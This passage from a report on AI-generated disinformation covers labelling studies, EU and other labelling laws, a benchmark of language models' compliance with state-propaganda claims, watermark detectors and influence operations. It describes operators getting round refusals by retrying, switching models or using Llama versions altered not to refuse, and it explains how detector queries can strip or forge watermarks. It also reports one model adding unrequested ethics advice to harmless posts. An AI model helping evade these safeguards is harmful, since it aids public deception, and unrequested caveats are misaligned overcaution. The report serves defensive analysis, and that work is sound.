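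By these figures, partial labelling reduces the overall sharing of falsehoods only if it covers more than about 32 percent of them:

(36.2 − 29.8) ÷ (36.2 − 16.1) = 0.318.

Platforms had labelled 14 (33 percent) of the 43 deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' searches on sensitive subjects. At that rate, the benefit and the harm of labelling would almost cancel out. The comparison is rough, because the experiment's warnings called a headline false, while an AI label describes how a picture was made. The effect on unlabelled posts probably also changes with the number of labels people see. Still, the comparison is a good reason to judge a labelling system by how much it misses as well as by how well each label works.

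When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, the extra belief in unmarked false headlines disappeared, presumably because participants no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. This result supports signing genuine news as well as labelling fakes.

Faulty records can undo some of that benefit. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed social media posts with provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made them doubt deceptive images, especially when it revealed that an image combined several pictures. But an incomplete or invalid record led some participants to disbelieve honest images. An expired certificate like Arizona's could therefore do more harm than no credential.

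Labels may also discourage creators from disclosing AI use. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts attracted less engagement, so those who disclose it may lose some of their audience to those who do not.

### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output and make it detectable as AI-made. Deployers, the organisations and professionals that use these systems, must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and the provider's hidden marks do not count as labels.

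According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. That deadline has passed. Deployers got no extra time, but they do not have to label material made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Providers that sign it promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a detector whose results ordinary people can understand (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Deployers promise to use a recognisable icon or label. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. A company that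 does not sign must show in another way that it complies, and may face more requests for information.

The EU AI Act's transparency duties do not cover several common participants in a laundering chain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media, unless the activity is professional or regularly earns money. They also exclude platforms and broadcasters that only pass on AI content made by others, although the Commission strongly encourages these organisations to preserve marks and labels. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

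If Article 50 had applied in February, it would have required OpenAI to mark the Sora clip, but it would not have required ZDF to label it, because someone else had made it. If ZDF had generated the clip itself, it would have counted as a deployer and had to label it. The lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work do not cover news reporting.

A publisher can leave AI-written text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, and a spell-check or quick approval is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

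The EU AI Act's labelling rule does much less against covert operations. A foreign operator who deliberately publishes deepfakes for Europeans falls under the Act, and posting them on the open internet can be enough to qualify. But an anonymous propagandist has no reason to comply, and regulators cannot impose a fine without identifying the person responsible.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and other public interests. It lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not AI produced them, as one possible measure. The Act does not directly require platforms to choose that measure, but Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the Commission recommends it in its election guidelines and asks platforms to keep labels on reshared posts. An amendment to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex in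 July 2026, gives the Commission itself power to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms.

### California, China, South Korea and India

California's rules go further than the EU's in specifying what platforms must do with existing records. The table covers California and three Asian countries, and is based mainly on a January 2026 summary by Young and colleagues. The Indian entry describes a 2025 proposal, and later versions may differ.

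| Place | Companies that provide generators | Platforms | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | From August 2026: a hidden disclosure in all output, an optional visible one, and a public detection tool | From January 2027: detect, keep where feasible, and display standard provenance data | From 2028: makers of new cameras and recorders must offer provenance data |
| China | Mark AI content, with a conspicuous label if it could mislead the public | Since September 2025: review and label AI content | Nobody may delete, alter or hide the required labels |
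| South Korea | Since January 2026: tell users when AI produced the output, especially if it looks or sounds real | No separate duty in the summary | No separate duty in the summary |
| India (2025 proposal) | A prominent label or a permanent identifier covering 10 percent of the picture or running time | Ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check their answers and label it | Uploaders to large platforms must answer |

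Mantzarlis is the source for the Chinese platform rule. Starting in January 2027, California will also forbid websites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering systems that do not add the required disclosures.

California's platform rule addresses the loss of Content Credentials during upload, a weakness that every upload test has found. If the rule works, a video that reaches Instagram with Content Credentials should still have them when a reporter finds it there. The words "to the extent technically feasible" could weaken the rule, because a platform may argue that it can't practically keep the original record when it compresses a video. C2PA already has a method for recording such changes, so regulators would have good grounds to reject that argument.

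Young and colleagues have two objections to California's approach. The first is that the law calls for disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that no current method can meet against a skilled attacker. The second, which matters more for laundering, is that a platform required to display any provenance data in a widely accepted format may end up displaying ordinary camera metadata, which anyone can edit. Someone could change the date on a photograph of an old explosion and upload it during a new war. The platform would then lend its own authority to the fake by showing the false date as information about the picture's origin. Platforms could avoid this by clearly separating signed records from unsigned ones.

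None of the duties in Young and colleagues' summary specifically requires a broadcaster to check or label AI footage it receives from others. China's ban on removing labels applies to organisations in general, so it could cover a broadcaster that cropped out a required mark. The European Commission notes that other laws or professional rules may require a broadcaster to label a deepfake made by a private person.

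## What the makers of AI generators can stop

Labelling laws do little against a covert operator whom regulators cannot identify. The company whose model he uses can do more, because it sees his requests, can recognise its own output later, and can close his account. But this works only if he uses its model for something important, and he often has alternatives.

### Refusing to promote a state's claims

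*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 language models would help spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. The researchers' software collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and officials tied to the three governments, and extracts the claims. One language model scores how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it, and another checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The researchers keep the claims with the highest harm scores, drop any the check finds true, and test the 17 models on 50 new ones each week.

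They request a post about each claim in four ways, from a plain request for a social media post to an elaborate prompt that gives the model the role of a news influencer or a campaigner. None of the prompts includes the claim's source. A second model then classifies each reply by whether it repeated the claim at full strength, made it worse, toned it down or left it out. The first two count as compliance. The judging model agreed with human raters about compliance 92.3 percent of the time.

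The table shows nine of the models as of July 2026. The last column comes from a separate check with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

| Model | Complied with state-backed claims | Made the claim worse | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% |
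| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63.8% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66.5% | 15.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 78.3% | 9.5% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate partly reflects caution about politics in general. It kept adding advice about journalistic ethics to harmless posts, which the judge counted as toning them down. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more useful for harmless posts, but it complied with nearly five times as many of the state-backed claims. Kimi K3 seems to do well on both measures, but it complied with only 24 percent of requests in a third test, which used accurate statements critical of China. Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of the 200 requests before the model could answer. A model can therefore refuse a request because it might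 offend a government, as well as because it might cause harm.

The plain request got the most compliance, so an operator hardly needs an elaborate cover story. Newer models are not always stricter. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2 percent of the state-backed claims, up from about 3 percent for its predecessor.

These are rates for single replies, and an operator can ask again. If a model complies 9 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, four attempts will produce at least one usable post for about 31 percent of claims (1 − 0.91⁴). The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a claim once will often refuse it again. But the operator can also switch to Ministral, so stopping an operation depends less on the strictest model than on the most permissive one that writes well enough.

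Quelle and colleagues tested only English requests, and they expect models to comply more often in other languages. They also measured how often models comply, not what effect the resulting posts have. Even an excellent post written by a model may reach few people, as when only 57 saw one of Fish Food's.

### Public figures and invented scenes

Image and video generators can refuse to depict particular people. In October 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). xAI's Grok allowed all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, though neither produced a good likeness of Zohran Mamdani. ChatGPT allowed about half. OpenAI's Sora was the strictest and showed only people who had opted in. Even so, the detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes with Sora within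 a day of its release.

These policies change quickly. OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's rules earlier that year and told public figures they could opt out by filling in a form. Google had just begun to allow realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and others. The test is more than a year old, so it is better evidence of how much companies differ than of what each allows today.

A ban on public figures also fails to block scenes without anyone famous. The clip that ZDF aired showed unnamed officers taking an unnamed woman's children, and it came from Sora, the strictest generator in the Tow Center's test. NewsGuard's fabricated clip of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old also came from Sora, though NewsGuard's test did not measure how often Sora refuses. A film-maker could have a good reason to request either scene, and the request would not show that the clip might end up in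 a news report.

### Requests that look harmless

Much of what an operation needs from a language model looks like ordinary office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. Trolling Stone's operators had articles translated into Argentinian Spanish. The Fish Food user pasted in an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for comments about it. Students and translators often make similar requests. Requests for short comments are especially hard to refuse, because a comment may contain only an opinion and no false statement to detect.

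Other requests from the same account can be much more revealing. OpenAI found that a Trolling Stone user in Pakistan had asked for help carrying out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day, and few honest people run fake accounts. The No Bell user's request for articles in the style of a human journalist is weak evidence, since plenty of honest people dislike the way ChatGPT writes. A company that examines an account's whole history can therefore catch operators whose individual requests it could not reasonably refuse, but it has to search through users' conversations to do so.

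### Checking for a company's own mark

The maker of an AI model can still help people identify a file after the model has generated it. An editor can use a hidden watermark only if she has a tool that reads it. In May 2025, Google announced such a tool in *SynthID Detector*, offering it to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026. OpenAI released its own public checker in May 2026.

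| Tool | Files | Whose output it recognises | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Gemini | Images, video, audio | Google | Gemini users |
| OpenAI's public checker | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI | The public |
| OpenAI's service for developers | Images, audio | OpenAI | Organisations with access, up to a rate limit |

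Google's portal can now read several companies' marks, so it is a good place for an editor to start with a suspicious clip. It is also safer than asking a chatbot to run the check. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that when users uploaded several files in one conversation, Gemini kept repeating the result for the first. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

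SynthID has helped to expose at least one prominent fake, a hoax picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell. It circulated in the summer of 2026, when he had been largely out of public view since going to hospital. The watermark was still readable after people had shared screenshots of the picture on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Gemini can also find a watermark in ten seconds of a video's soundtrack even when it finds none in the pictures. This would help detect a fake like the Mark Carney video, which combined real footage with a cloned voice, if the voice came from a participating company.

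Google's list still omits the makers of many generators. Meta uses its own watermark, and Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some cropped images, according to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight. None of the companies on Google's list makes Flux 2, which left traces in one of the SalamPix pictures. OpenAI is on the list, but its videos may lack the watermark. The portal would therefore probably have missed both the Flux picture and ZDF's Sora clip. PPC Land reports that the EU's voluntary code sets 2 February 2027 as the target date for detectors that work across companies. Such detectors should close some of these gaps.

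A photo agency that receives 60,000 pictures a day needs a service that its software can query automatically, not a website. OpenAI offers one that reports Content Credentials and SynthID separately and gives no overall verdict, so the agency has to decide how to treat a file with one signal but not the other. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that organisations could register for early access to a similar service from Google.

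Text is harder to check. Google's portal accepts pictures, video and audio, so an editor could not have used it on Dr Manuel Godsin's articles. OpenAI began extending its provenance work to text in the EU in October 2026, but Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken a text watermark. Operators often use models for both tasks. According to PPC Land, the EU's code requires marks only in texts of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which leaves out most social media comments.

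### Who should have access to a detector

An open detector also helps people who want to defeat the watermark. An attacker can keep changing a marked picture slightly and uploading it again until the detector no longer finds the mark. He could also try altering a genuine photograph until the detector reports it as AI-made. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) discusses this problem, which earlier researchers called the "detection dilemma": detectors become less effective as more people can use them. The paper adds that in most current systems the detector contains the same secret key as the generator, so anyone who obtained the software could forge marks. A company can keep the key secret by offering the detector only through a website.

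*SynthID-Image* mentions limiting how fast people can query a detector as one defence. It describes perfect security as impossible and aims to make important attacks difficult and expensive. Requiring an account probably helps, because Google can block someone who uploads hundreds of versions of one picture. But a reporter then has to sign in through a large technology company to check a sensitive file.

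On balance, Google was probably right to open the portal. Attacking a watermark takes work, and a person willing to do it could more easily choose a generator that adds no mark. Editors and broadcasters who use AI-made pictures by mistake do not try to remove the watermark, and they gain the most from an easy check. Forging a watermark is a more serious danger than removing one, because a false positive on a real picture of an air strike would carry Google's authority. An editor who gets a positive result should still ask the photographer for other frames before rejecting the picture.

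Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to estimate how much of a platform's content is synthetic, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease. Weak or partly damaged marks are good enough for that. Researchers could use the estimates to learn how common synthetic content is in the places they study, but the estimates would not help an editor who has an hour to decide about one clip.

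### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes the clearest case of an operation continuing after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and was about to become Japan's prime minister. The user proposed to spread negative comments about her, send politicians complaints from supposed foreign residents, accuse her of far-right sympathies, stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia.

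ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered all six themes except Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had launched hashtags and approached Japanese influencers. OpenAI then found one of the hashtags, which means "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The posts did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, though one Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

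The refusal evidently did not stop the campaign, because the user already had a plan and only needed help improving it. The refusal may have made the campaign slightly worse. The first hashtag was in awkward Japanese, and the operators seem to have switched to a more idiomatic version in November. ChatGPT could probably have suggested the better wording at the start.

Hardly anyone saw the results. OpenAI found no version of the campaign's video on YouTube with more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI may have missed some posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those removals probably did more to limit the campaign than the refusal did.

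OpenAI knew what to look for only because the user came back. If it had banned the account after the first request, it would not have seen the status report, and its investigators might never have connected the hashtag with Chinese law enforcement. Watching an account longer before banning it can be worthwhile when the user wants only an internal document polished, but would be much harder to defend if the model were writing the public posts.

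### What bans and published reports achieve

A banned operator can open another account or switch to another company's model. No Bell's user was already using a second model, having asked ChatGPT for prompts to use in Gemini. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but Russian operators get around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains. The effect of bans is harder to measure than their number because an operator who returns will try to look like someone new.

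Publishing the findings can do more lasting damage than banning accounts, because other companies and editors can act on them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation called Bogus Bylines. According to Bot Mutiny, the operation placed almost 100 articles under invented names. An editor who knows one of these names can search the archive for it and reject the next article. An operator can get a new ChatGPT account in minutes, but an invented writer with dozens of published articles takes much longer to replace.

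The same report exposes a Russian operation called Dark Clark, which mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI put it in category five on the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these reports gave information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. The operators may have exaggerated their success, since they were writing for their boss.

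Exposing an operation can also help other operators, who can read the reports and learn which habits gave it away. That is a reason to withhold some details of how investigators found the operation, but not the names of its outlets and authors, which publishers need.

### Models that run on the operator's own computer

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it. Anyone can download the model and use it without sending requests to the developer, so the developer cannot see what users ask, close an account or recall the model. CopyCop apparently used versions of Llama 3 in this way, some altered so that they would not refuse requests. The user behind the Takaichi plan claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

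Before releasing a downloadable model, developers can train it to refuse, but many operators would not need to remove the refusals. The Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Ministral models in InfoOps Bench complied with 62 to 91 percent of the state-backed claims. Ministral 3B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, complied with 88 percent. Models available only through the developer's service are not necessarily stricter, since Gemini 3.6 Flash complied with 64 percent. But Google can monitor its users and tighten its rules. Moonshot's blocks on criticism of China worked because the requests passed through its own service.

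Watermarks have the same weakness because, as Susser and colleagues point out, they depend on the model's provider, so content from self-hosted models can go unmarked. Refusals, watermarks and bans should therefore work best against people who want a quick result and will not set up their own system, such as those running a small content farm. A state agency with servers and technical staff can avoid all three.

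### Operations that need little AI

Some operations would lose little without a language model. Dark Clark's main front was the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators ran it through an invented person called Mia Clark, and its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published was the employees' original research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but refusing those requests would not have affected the center, its staff or its reputation. The International Burke Institute likewise relied on work copied from real scholars, and Storm-1516 still films actors.

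Writing can be a small part of an influence campaign, as Rybar's business plans show. The main Fish Food user had ChatGPT translate a list of services Rybar could offer clients, including paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Other requests outlined campaigns in Africa with local agents and large public events, the most ambitious of which had an estimated cost of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans. If someone did, and lost access to ChatGPT, they would have to hire a translator, which would cost very little compared with the agents, events and paid articles.
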